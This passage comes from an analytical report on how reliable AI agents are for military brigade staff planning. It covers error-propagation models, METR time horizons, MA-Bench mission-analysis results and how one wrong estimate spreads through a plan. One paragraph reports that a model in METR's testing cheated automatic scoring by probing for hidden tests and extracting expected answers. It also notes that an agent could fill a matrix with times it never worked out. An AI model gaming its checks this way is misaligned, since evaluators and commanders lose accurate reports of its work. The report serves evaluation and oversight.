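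- *Clean*: the work so far contains no mistake.
- *Contaminated*: it contains a mistake that later steps may use, but the agent can still correct it.
- *Failed*: the damage is beyond repair, for example because a battalion has already moved on a wrong order.

At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q, the error rate. A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r, the recovery rate, or fails with probability b, the failure rate. Otherwise it stays as it is. The shares of runs in each state after the next step are therefore:

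clean (next) = (1 − q) × clean + r × contaminated

contaminated (next) = q × clean + (1 − r − b) × contaminated

failed (next) = failed + b × contaminated

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of error at each determination. After one determination, 99% of its runs are clean and 1% are contaminated. If it never repairs a contaminated run, 98.01% are clean after two determinations, which matches p^n. If it has a 20% chance of repairing a contaminated run at each step, 98.21% are clean. This gap of 0.2 percentage points grows over the 300 determinations of the bridge plan.

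| Recovery rate per step | Clean | Contaminated | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 15% | 80% |
| 0.23% | 10% | 15% | 75% |
| 20% | 83% | 4% | 13% |

With no recovery, the share of plans that end up free of mistakes is 0.99^300. With a 20% recovery rate, a mistake survives for about five steps on average, and 83% of plans end up free of mistakes even though the agent's error rate is unchanged. To get the same result through accuracy alone, the agent would have to cut its error rate from 1% to 0.06%. All these rates are illustrative. The model is also optimistic, because it treats a plan with five mistakes as no harder to repair than a plan with one.

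The middle row is based on *ReflectPO* (2026), which reports how often Qwen3-8B, a small model, recovered from its errors in two tests of multi-step tool use. Qwen3-8B made at least one error in 79% of runs on one test and 96% on the other. It recovered from 18.74% of its wrong steps, and it corrected every error in 14.19% of the runs that contained any. In the three-state model, the share of contaminations that eventually end in recovery is r / (r + b), so with a failure rate b of 1%, a share of 18.74% implies a recovery rate r of about 0.23% per step. Larger models may well do better, but at this rate recovery raises the share of clean bridge plans by only five percentage points.

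Agents can fail to recover from a mistake even though the information they need is often in front of them. Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems on question-answering and programming tasks. The original mistake typically came 18% of the way through, which in the example brigade plan would be during mission analysis. In 68 of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run ended, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Usually the agent changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. These figures can't show how often agents recover overall, because a sample of failed runs leaves out those in which recovery worked.

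Some mistakes are easier to recover from than others. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) uses a similar model but splits contamination into errors that the software rejects and errors that pass silently, each with its own recovery rate. If an agent enters a grid reference with a digit missing, the map database returns an error message and the agent can try again. A valid reference for the wrong hill produces no error message, so the mistake goes into the plan. A headquarters could estimate these recovery rates from its own logs. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits a comparable chain, which ends in either success or failure, to recorded agent runs.

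Checking each result before the agent uses it is another way to stop contamination, and it has a precise limit. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analyze an agent that makes up to R attempts at each step and keeps the first one that passes a check. If the check rejects an attempt with probability ρ, and a share α of the accepted results is wrong, the chance that all N steps are right is at least:

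[(1 − ρ^R) × (1 − α)]^N

The term ρ^R is the chance that all the agent's attempts at a step fail the check. In the paper's hypothetical example, the check rejects half of all attempts, 0.02% of the accepted results are wrong, and the agent has 12 tries per step. Over 100 steps, it succeeds at least 95.6% of the time. Over the 300 determinations of the bridge plan, the figure drops to 88%. Allowing 20 tries raises it to 94%, but more tries don't improve on that, because the remaining risk comes from wrong results that pass the check, such as an incorrect depth for the ford.

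### When p^n is too low and when it is too high

If the accuracy figure is right for the whole run, p^n can greatly underestimate the share of error-free plans but can overestimate it only slightly. At 99.9% accuracy, each of the 300 determinations in the bridge plan has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Those chances add up to 30%, so at least 70% of the plans must be free of error, however the mistakes are spread. The formula gives 74%. If all the mistakes fell into the same few plans, the share could be as high as 99.9%.

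The formula is too pessimistic when mistakes cluster or when someone fixes them before they do harm. It is also a little too strict because it counts every mistake as fatal, even though about 55 of the 300 determinations concern the course of action that the commander rejects. At 99% accuracy per determination, leaving those out raises the chance of an error-free plan from 5% to nearly 9%.

The estimate becomes too optimistic when the accuracy figure is higher than the agent's actual accuracy over a long plan. A vendor might test an agent on single questions and report 99.9%, though the same agent drops to 99% late in a long run. A figure from short tests is best treated as an upper limit. A figure from complete plans already includes the late decline and the derailed runs, so raising it to the power of 300 will probably give too low a result.

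Per-step accuracy assumes correct inputs, so neither kind of figure covers mistakes in the information the agent receives, such as a division report that gives the wrong depth for the ford.

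## Applying measured agent time horizons to staff work

The calculations so far assumed a per-step accuracy for the agent, but a staff can also estimate the risk from measurements of whole tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has timed skilled people on a large set of tasks and recorded how often agents complete the same tasks. A staff that knows how many hours its officers need for a product can use the agents' success rate on tasks of that length as an estimate, provided that staff work resembles METR's tasks.

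### How METR measures a time horizon

An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is based on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. The agent attempts each task six times, and software scores the results.

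METR next fits a curve to those results. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, it is a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time, which means that each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by the same factor:

success = 1 / (1 + (t / T50)^β)

Here t is the task length, β sets how steeply success falls, and T50 is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

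The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that an agent has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

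### The latest values

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about three hours. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives the 80% horizon as four hours.

Estimates were highly uncertain even below that limit. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite has few very long tasks and that METR often had to guess how long those would take a person.

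*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of November 20, 2026, covers longer tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Because Faisal's report is secondhand, from The Information, the calculations below start from 16 hours and use 40 hours as a more favorable case.

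### The constant-hazard model

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. Suppose a task is a series of steps, any of which can end the attempt, and longer tasks have more of them. If the hazard rate, the chance of a first failure in the next hour given none so far, never changes, success halves with every T50 of human time:

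success = 2^(−t / T50)

This is p^n with hours in place of determinations. A 16-hour horizon means a 4.2% chance of failure in each hour of human work. Solving for t gives the length an agent can complete at any chosen success rate s:

t = T50 × log2(1/s)

At an 80% success rate, the logarithm is 0.32 and t is about 5 hours. At 99%, the logarithm is 0.0145 and t is about 14 minutes. An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person two days would therefore be highly reliable only on tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes.

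The measured 80% horizon is three hours, while a constant hazard predicts about five. At three hours, a constant hazard predicts that 12% of attempts fail, but METR's curve shows 20% failing. Naam's figure of four hours is also below the predicted 80% horizon. The gap may be wider, because the 50% horizon of 16 hours is a lower bound. If the true 50% horizon were 24 hours, the model would predict an 80% horizon of nearly eight hours.

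Earlier models show the same pattern. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), which introduced the method, reported 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. A constant hazard predicts a ratio of about three. Agents fail more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than a constant hazard would imply.

### Does the risk fall during a task?

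One way to fit this pattern is to let the hazard change. A Weibull curve does so with one extra number, κ:

success = 2^(−(t / T50)^κ)

When κ is 1, the hazard is constant, and when κ is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. A curve with 50% success at 16 hours and 80% at three hours has a κ of about 0.68. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a fit by Hamilton in which leading models have a κ between 0.6 and 0.9. Ord also dropped the assumption of a constant hazard in 2026 and concluded that hazard rates decline during a task.

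A mix of easy and hard tasks can produce a curve of the same shape even if the hazard in each task is constant. A headquarters therefore can't conclude from the curve that an agent ten hours into an order is safer than one that has just started, or that officers can check its later work less closely. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 4 hours and the other half have one of 64 hours. The 50% horizon for the mixture is 12 hours. About 27% of attempts fail in the first four hours, but only 10% of the survivors fail between hours 12 and 16. The failure rate drops because most attempts at the hard tasks have failed by then and the survivors are mostly working on easy ones, not because any attempt has become safer.

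Zhao proves that this ambiguity is general. Any METR-type curve with β of 1 or less could come from tasks with constant hazards or from tasks with rising hazards. An agent's curve has a β in that range whenever its 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, which is true of Claude Mythos Preview on either figure.

Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate the explanations. If the hazard is constant within each task, two attempts at a four-hour task both succeed as often as one attempt at an eight-hour task. If both succeed more often than that, the hazard rises within tasks. Zhao applied this test to METR's data. In the original suite, the attempts that METR ran in separate batches pointed to a rising hazard for all five frontier models. In the newer suite, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The test also assumes that a long task behaves like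 a short one that continues for longer, which METR's data cannot confirm because no task appears at two lengths. The apparent rise could also occur because human time is a loose guide to how hard a task is for an agent.

The choice of curve has little effect near 50% reliability but a large effect at high reliability. All three curves below have a 50% horizon of 16 hours, and the last two also have an 80% horizon of three hours.

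| Chance of success | Constant hazard | Weibull curve | METR-type curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 1 hour | 1.1 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 2 minutes | 4 minutes |

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could decide the result. If 1% of the tasks were impossible because of a bug, even a perfect agent would only just reach 99%.

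### From one matrix to a whole plan

The table applies a constant hazard rate to the elapsed hours and person-hours that a brigade staff needs to produce its synchronization matrix and the whole example plan.

| Work | Length used | 16-hour horizon | 40-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix, elapsed time | 4 hours | 84% | 93% |
| Matrix, person-hours | 16 hours | 50% | 76% |
| Whole plan, elapsed time | 12 hours | 59% | 81% |
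| Whole plan, person-hours | 137 hours | 0.3% | 9% |

Person-hours are much closer to what METR measures, because METR times people who work alone. Elapsed time is also a poor measure because it depends on how many officers share the work. If the brigade put twice as many officers on the plan and finished in six hours, the agent's estimated chance of success would rise from 59% to 77%, though its work would be the same. Person-hours are probably a little too strict, because some of them go to meetings and handovers that a single agent doesn't need.

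METR counts a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task, because many people could split them up. A plan is not one long task in this sense either. The bridge plan falls between the two cases because it combines long chains of dependent determinations with many independent ones.

If the hazard is constant and every part has to succeed, the plan's chance of success is the same however the staff divides it. Each of the 300 determinations takes 27 minutes and has about a 98% chance of success, and multiplying the unrounded chances again gives about 0.3%. The METR-type curve gives contradictory answers. It gives the plan a 14% chance as a single 137-hour task, but it gives each determination a 95% chance, and 0.95^300 is about 1 in 5 million. Multiplying is valid only if the parts fail independently. The curve is an average over very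 different tasks, some of which an agent almost always completes and some of which it almost never does. An agent that understands one part of the bridge plan may well understand the rest, so its successes are likely to be correlated.

The 0.3% figure is therefore rough even if its assumptions hold, and one of them is that the first failure ends the plan. With a constant hazard and a 16-hour horizon, the agent fails on average once for every 23 hours the work would take a human. If officers found and fixed each failure and let the agent continue, they would handle about six in the bridge plan.

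### Which staff work resembles METR's tasks

METR designs its tasks so that a newcomer can do them without background knowledge. It compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could finish in that time, and thinks its times probably overstate how long an expert would need. The 16 person-hours for the matrix are for officers who know the brigade and its procedures. An outsider might take three times as long. The matrix would then be a 48-hour task on METR's scale, and the agent's chance of success would fall from 50% to 13%.

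The human times are also uncertain in other ways. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty included. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 16-hour horizon could be from 7 to 37 hours, and the chance of success on the matrix from 20% to 74%. Counting the failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

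Dividing the work more finely may help less than the curves suggest. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-estimated the relation between human time and difficulty for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rose steadily outside that range. If the same is true of staff work, cutting a half-hour determination into five-minute pieces would leave each piece about as hard for the agent as the original, and the agent would have to get every piece right.

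The kind of work probably matters more than its length. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. METR found that horizons outside software differed in length but showed similar exponential growth, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Agents also perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test does.

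Some staff work is easy to test automatically. Software can check whether a battalion covers 24 kilometers in three hours, or whether two units have the same road at the same time. But a person has to judge whether an attack through the ford would surprise the enemy. METR's November update included tasks that also require judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in one of them, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of them useful. Designing an evaluation is much like developing a course of action (COA), since both require an original proposal that an expert would want to use. A work-week time horizon on software tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent can devise a good COA.

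Automatic scoring also lets an agent pass without doing the work. METR (2026) found this repeatedly when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face, and in another task it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup, and the measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. A headquarters that accepts a matrix because every cell is full would have the same problem, because an agent can fill cells with plausible times it never worked out.

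Records of real work give lower numbers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed on their own 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. This implies a 50% horizon of roughly three hours. An agent with that horizon would have about a 2% chance of completing the 16-hour matrix. Success rates varied by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing certain kinds of code. Naam calculates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, both shorter than the 27 minutes that an average determination takes in the bridge plan. The OpenAI figure already includes his allowance for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

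Real research is a better guide to staff work than METR's suite in one important way, because the people who would otherwise do the tasks know the organization and its systems. But research differs from staff work, and some of the work OpenAI's agents do is coding, at which models are strongest. A staff would be unwise to assume better results on its own products until it has tested them.

### Conclusions that don't depend on the exact horizon

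The tasks an agent can complete reliably are far shorter than its headline horizon. On the three curves above, the 80% horizon is between a third and a fifth of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is between 70 and 500 times shorter than the 50% horizon. A vendor's claim that an agent can do 16 hours of work therefore gives a commander little basis for using its fuel estimate without checking it.

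A single agent working without human help is also unlikely to produce a complete plan successfully at present. Even with a 40-hour horizon and the more generous METR-type curve, it would have only about a 27% chance of completing the bridge plan, which takes 137 person-hours, and that estimate doesn't account for judgment or missing local knowledge. Agents are more likely to succeed at single products, especially short ones that software can test.

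How long this will remain true is much less certain. If the hazard is constant, a 90% chance of success on the whole plan requires a horizon of about 900 hours. An agent with a 40-hour horizon would need four and a half doublings to get there, which would take 16 months at the 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reports. OpenAI's figures suggest slower progress on real work. Between March and October, its success rate rose from 23% to 46% on the shorter tasks and from 13% to 35% on the longer ones. If the shorter tasks average three hours and the longer ones six, the implied horizon doubled about every seven or eight months. At that rate, an agent that starts at three or four hours would need about five years to reach 900. Both estimates are crude extrapolations, but they show how much the timing depends on which kind of task a brigade's plan resembles.

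A headquarters could find out by measuring the agent's horizon on its own staff work. It would use orders from past exercises, record how long its officers need for each product, and run the agent several times on each. Zhao's missing experiment, the same task at several lengths, is easy to set up with a synchronization matrix, because the staff can ask for one covering six hours of the operation, then 12, then 24. A few dozen runs would give a useful estimate of the 50% horizon for that product. Showing that the agent is 99% reliable would take about 300 runs without a failure, since an agent with exactly that reliability would complete all 300 only 5% of the time.

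## Errors in mission analysis and intelligence, and the products that depend on them

Mission analysis accounts for 110 of the 300 determinations in the example brigade plan, more than any other step, and every later step draws on it. MA-Bench tests language models on this step, using the checklists that the figure of 110 comes from.

### How MA-Bench grades a brief

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues published MA-Bench in October 2026. Each of its ten scenarios is an invented joint crisis in a real place. In a single prompt, the model receives a packet of 10 to 12 documents, including the initiating order, intelligence summaries, a country study and the commander's guidance. The packets are deliberately incomplete, and they contain some unconfirmed reports and some figures that don't match across sources. The model then writes a mission analysis brief of at most 3,000 words.

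The 1,257 checklist items fall into three groups of similar size: facts that one document states outright, conclusions that combine several facts, and judgments that don't appear in any document. In one scenario, US forces must protect Cuban civilians while their staffs also plan for a possible regime change. One factual item for this scenario is whether the brief mentions the no-fly zone off Cuba, and one judgment item is whether it notes the tension between the two efforts and the need to keep them apart.

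Each item also has a weight. A requirement is worth 9 points if it is critically important, 5 if important and 2 if only slightly important. A listed mistake costs 5 points, or 9 if it is critical. The score is:

score = (points for requirements met − points for mistakes made) / points for all requirements

Suppose a short checklist for the bridge has three requirements: the position of the enemy reserve (9 points), the depth of the ford (5) and the time of moonrise (2). Treating an unconfirmed report as a fact is a critical mistake and subtracts 9 points. A blank page scores 0. A brief that covers the reserve and the ford and avoids the mistake scores 14/16, or 0.88, while a brief that covers all three requirements but makes the mistake scores 7/16, or 0.44.

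The grader is GPT-5.6, a language model that sees the checklist and the brief but not the packet. To validate its grades, four qualified planners graded 190 of the same items. The planners often disagreed with each other (their average kappa was 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-5.6 matched the planners' majority grade on 78% of the 164 items that had one, and agreed with the planners about as well as they agreed with each other. A second grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ranked the models in nearly the same order.

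The grading is less trustworthy for mistakes than for requirements. On the 42 mistake items that had a majority, the planners' percentages imply they found the mistake 7 times, while GPT-5.6 found it 19 times. Confusing wording may explain part of the gap, because a "pass" on these items means the mistake is present, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues later corrected 13 of the items. Even so, the published counts of mistakes may be too high.

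### What twenty models got right

Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 did best, with 62% of items right and a weighted score of 0.57. The weakest of the twenty models got 38% right and scored 0.30. These percentages slightly overstate performance, because avoiding a listed mistake counts as a right answer, so a blank page would get about 12%. Muse Spark 1.3 included 59% of the things that a good brief should contain.

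The pooled results for sixteen of the models show where the gaps are.

| Part of the checklist | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| Facts stated in one document | 58% |
| Conclusions that combine several facts | 49% |
| Judgments that the model must infer | 33% |
| Limits on the operation | 72% |
| Enemy and surroundings | 48% |
| Assumptions | 42% |
| Decision points and areas to watch | 38% |
| Commander's information requirements | 31% |

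The models were much better at describing a situation than at anticipating the decisions it would require. They met 57% of the critically important requirements but 38% of the important ones, so they tended to identify the main point and miss its implications. They made three to five of the listed mistakes per brief, about two of them critical. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest, 3.1 on average, but came fifth on the weighted score, so a brief with relatively few mistakes can still be incomplete.

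Extra reasoning didn't reliably help, but removing the word limit raised the average score by about 0.10 and moved Claude Opus 5 from third place to first, with 0.70. The models could therefore have produced some of the missing material, but had used the space for something else. The word limit doesn't fully explain the gaps, because GPT-6 Astra averaged 2,333 words, never reached the limit, and still failed more than half of the requirements. A separate problem affected Claude Fable 5.1, whose provider's content filter cut off 9 of its 50 briefs.

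The results cover only one stage of planning, and the models answered a single prompt, whereas an agent could reread the packet and revise its draft. The study also has no human-written brief for comparison, because a planning team would need a week or more to write one. We therefore don't know how a real staff would score, which might be 90% or 60%. Three of the four authors work at Scale AI, and plain models' poor scores help make the case for the company's planning software. But the authors released the packets, checklists and graded briefs, so outsiders can check the work.

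At Muse Spark 1.3's rate, about 45 of the 110 determinations in the bridge staff's mission analysis would be missing or inadequate. At 99% per-step accuracy, about one would be wrong. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the experts left easy items off the checklists and someone may fill a gap later, but 99% still looks optimistic for this step.

### An omission leaves nothing to check

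Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues sorted the 31,882 failed requirements by keywords in the grader's explanations. The brief omitted the required point in 60% of cases, covered it incompletely in 8%, and was wrong or unsupported in about 2%. They could not classify 28% by keyword, so the true share of omissions may be higher.

One of Claude Opus 5's briefs on the Cuban scenario shows why omissions are hard to catch. The packet has a table of seven governments that might help with patrols or take in refugees. The brief cites the table three times but refers only to "willing regional partners". Anyone checking the citations would find them correct, but a staff officer who had to call the embassies would not know from the brief which governments to contact. Another of the model's briefs on the same scenario named them within the word limit.

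If an agent leaves the enemy reserve out of the bridge plan, the order contains no false statement about the reserve. The times are still consistent, the units are in the right places, and software that compares the annexes finds no conflict. A reviewer can notice the omission only by checking the plan against a separate list of what the analysis should cover or by rereading the intelligence reports.

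Giving a monitor a list of the task's requirements helps it notice when an agent has ignored one, but it can still miss most cases. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model watch coding agents at work and flag runs that were already beyond recovery. Given only the task's name, the model caught 3% of the failures in which the agent had ignored a stated requirement. Given the main requirements as well, it caught 22%.

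### One wrong estimate of the enemy reserve

A reviewer can at least question a false statement, but the statement can also shape every product that follows. Suppose a drone crew sees ten tanks in a town 60 kilometers from the bridge, a few hours before the division's order arrives. The agent that drafts the intelligence estimate concludes that they are the enemy's reserve and need four hours to reach the bridge. After dark, the tanks move unseen to a wood 15 kilometers from the bridge, which they can now reach in an hour.

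The brigade attacks at 5:30 a.m. If the enemy calls for its reserve at once, the reserve will arrive at 6:30, not at 9:30 as the staff expects.

| Stage | What the staff builds on the estimate | What could expose the error |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy COAs | The tanks wait in the town and counterattack at 9:30 | A second enemy COA in which the tanks start somewhere else |
| Information requirements | The commander asks whether the tanks have left, and a drone watches the road out of town | A look at the town itself, which would show that they have gone |
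| War game | The brigade has time to bring its antitank weapons across the river | An officer who plays the enemy and may move the tanks at night |
| Decision points | If the drone sees tanks on the road, the antitank company crosses early | A rule for what to do when nobody has seen the tanks for 12 hours |
| Order | The reserve is four hours away, and the antitank company crosses at 8:00 | The time and source of the sighting, printed next to the distance |

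The information requirement does the most damage. The drone starts watching the road after the tanks have left, so it sees an empty road, just as it would if the tanks were still in the town. The empty road is therefore no evidence either way, but a staff that expects the tanks to stay put would see it as confirmation. A better question would be whether anyone can see the tanks now.

The error also becomes harder to find as the plan grows. At the start, an officer can check one sentence against one drone report. By the time the order is ready, the 9:30 counterattack appears in the war game, the synchronization matrix and the plan for the antitank company. A reviewer who compares these products with each other will find no conflict, because they all contain the same error.

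Information requirements and decision points are two of the places where this error could be discovered, but they are also the parts of mission analysis on which the models met the fewest requirements in MA-Bench.

### How a guess hardens into a fact

The agent's first draft may have described the tanks as "probably still in the town, based on one sighting". But the war game needs an arrival time, and a cell in the synchronization matrix has room for little more than "9:30", so after a few products the word "probably" has disappeared.

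MA-Bench penalizes briefs that present uncertain intelligence as fact, for example by reporting a moderately confident attribution to Iranian proxies as confirmed. In the checklists' section on known facts, the models made 44% of the listed mistakes, compared with 27% overall.

Language models also tend to make text sound more certain when asked only to reword it. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase or rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty of a sentence as to lower it. One radiology report gave lung disease as a possible explanation for what the X-ray showed, but a model's paraphrase stated it as the cause. Instructing the models to preserve certainty reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

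Repeated paraphrasing inflated certainty further in the medical text. A Claude 4.5 model had made 20% of the sentences sound more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. If each paraphrase had an independent 20% chance of inflating a sentence, and none reversed it, the figure after five would be 67%. The measured figure was lower probably because some sentences are much easier to inflate than others, and perhaps also because some later paraphrases restored the doubt. The measurements are rough, because a language model judged which version sounded more certain, and the people who checked its judgments often disagreed with each other.

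Staff officers have the same weakness. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people exaggerate about 30% of scientific findings when reporting them in the media. But a chain of agents can rewrite an estimate many times in a few minutes, with nobody present who remembers the original wording.

Relaying a text repeatedly can make it less confident as well as more. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed texts through chains of 100 relays, in which one model received each message and forwarded the important parts. In a news article with 26 marked details, about nine survived on average, and most of the loss came in the first 20 relays. Names and places tended to last, while hedges and supporting evidence disappeared quickly. But texts that started with different levels of certainty all drifted toward moderate confidence. A firm report could therefore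 reach the commander sounding less certain than the evidence warrants, and a doubtful one more certain. The study used only one model, and telling it to forward the important parts encouraged some of the loss.

Human readers found the relayed texts more credible and polished than the originals, though they remembered fewer of the facts. Software that checks the result can be misled in a similar way. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes a checker that receives a polished answer without the earlier doubts that should have prompted a closer look. In the paper's web search example, the final answer can hide an unresolved choice between two people.

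A fairly simple partial remedy is to have each agent read the original record. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) measured what six models lost when one agent handed its work to the next. Most of the loss came from summarizing earlier summaries, and that loss disappeared when the agents wrote each summary from the original record. In the bridge plan, the agent that writes the order would read the drone crew's report as well as the results of the war game, so it would at least see how old the sighting was.

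### When ten products share one mistake

The 9:30 counterattack is a common-cause error, a single mistake that makes several products wrong together. Multiplying the products' individual accuracies gives a misleading estimate of this risk.

Suppose the estimate of the reserve is right 80% of the time and feeds ten products, such as the war game, the matrix and the antitank plan. If the estimate is right, each product has a 95% chance of being sound. If it is wrong, all ten are unsound. The chance that all ten are sound is:

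0.80 × 0.95^10 = 0.80 × 0.60 = 48%

Each product is sound 76% of the time (0.80 × 0.95). Someone who knew only this average and assumed that the products fail independently would get a different answer, that all ten are sound only 6% of the time (0.76^10).

Plans have an average of 2.4 unsound products in both cases, but the distribution across plans differs. If failures were independent, almost every plan would have a few unsound products, and about one plan in 1.6 million would have ten. With the shared estimate, 48% of plans have no unsound products, 32% have at least one caused only by separate mistakes, and 20% have ten.

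This changes which improvements are worth making. Raising the accuracy of each product from 95% to 99% increases the chance that all ten are sound from 48% to 72%, but everything is still wrong in 20% of plans. Raising the accuracy of the estimate from 80% to 90% increases the chance that all ten are sound only to 54%, but it halves the share of plans in which everything is wrong, to 10%. A brigade can usually work around one bad annex, but it has little else to rely on if ten products are wrong in the same way.

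It also changes how much a reviewer learns from one good check. Suppose an officer compares the antitank plan with fresh evidence from outside the plan, such as a new drone flight. If the antitank plan is sound, the estimate must be right under these assumptions, and there is a 63% chance that the other nine products are all sound. If it is unsound, there is an 83% chance that the estimate and the other nine products are all wrong. Comparing the antitank plan with the matrix would reveal much less, because both use the same arrival time. Asking a second agent to redo the estimate from the same drone report may not help much either.

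The strict division between right and wrong is a simplification. If the tanks were three hours away instead of four, some of the ten products would still be usable. But early errors spread in a similar way in software projects. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) tests agents that develop the same program through a series of milestones, and reports that a single early mistake can cause failures in dozens of later milestones. Even with Claude Opus 4.6, faults inherited from earlier work made up a growing share of the errors as the project went on.

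### Early errors and late symptoms

A staff can limit the damage from an error in mission analysis if it notices the error quickly, but errors are usually slow to become apparent in the agents that researchers have studied most closely.

Zhao and colleagues examined 1,184 failed runs by coding agents using seven models from 2025 in three software setups. Human annotators marked three moments in each run: the error that decided the outcome, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. Half of the runs contained the decisive error by step 7, were beyond recovery by about step 12, and showed a visible sign of trouble by about step 16. A typical failed run lasted 27 steps.

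If the same proportions held for the bridge plan, the decisive error would fall in mission analysis, the chance to recover would end during COA development, and the first sign of the error would appear in the war game. This is only an analogy, and the annotators knew how each run had ended when they looked for its decisive error. But the causes are also familiar. The most common, behind 31% of the failures, was an unverified assumption about the task or its surroundings.

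In one run, an agent tried to move into a project folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, so the agent assumed it had worked. It then built an entire website in the wrong place. The first error message came at step 23, when it tried to save the work to the project. An agent could make the same mistake with the drone over the empty road, by treating the absence of a warning as evidence that nothing is wrong.

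An error did not always make a run fail, and 71% of successful runs also contained at least one. The agents reacted to a warning sign in 92% of successful runs, but in only 37% of failed runs did they react before the run was beyond recovery. The figure for failed runs may be a little low, because annotators would not count a late correction if the run still failed.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 2,518 runs. After the first mistake, the agent did not complete the task in 69.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never noticed the mistake. Among the failed runs in software engineering and computer use, 84% ended on a step that looked correct. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues annotated, the gap between the original mistake and its symptom was typically two-thirds of the run's length.

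Rahman and colleagues also found that after a wrong step, the next one was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong, though difficult tasks probably account for some of that. About 43% of the failed runs went wrong gradually, with no single turning point, so a search for one bad estimate would miss many failures.

Feedback made a large difference. Software engineering agents often failed to notice their own mistakes, but still completed 72% of the tasks in which they made one, because failing tests pointed them to the problem. Agents that worked in a computer terminal on a wider range of tasks noticed their mistakes more often, but completed only 19% of such tasks, because they got less useful feedback. Mission analysis is closer to the second case, because no test fails when an agent puts the tanks in the wrong town. The error may not become clear until the tanks appear at 6:30 a.m.

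A reviewer may blame the wrong product even after a problem appears. *TrajAudit* (2026) describes a tool that looks for the decisive error in failed coding runs. When the error came in the first fifth of the run, the tool found it 19% to 26% of the time, compared with 54% to 57% when it came near the middle. Of its wrong answers, 81% pointed to a step after the true one, by an average of 14.5 steps. In the bridge plan, a similar tool might flag the war game because the antitank weapons cross too late. If the staff then moved the crossing from 8:00 to 7:00, the tanks would still arrive first.

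## Courses of action that must satisfy many constraints

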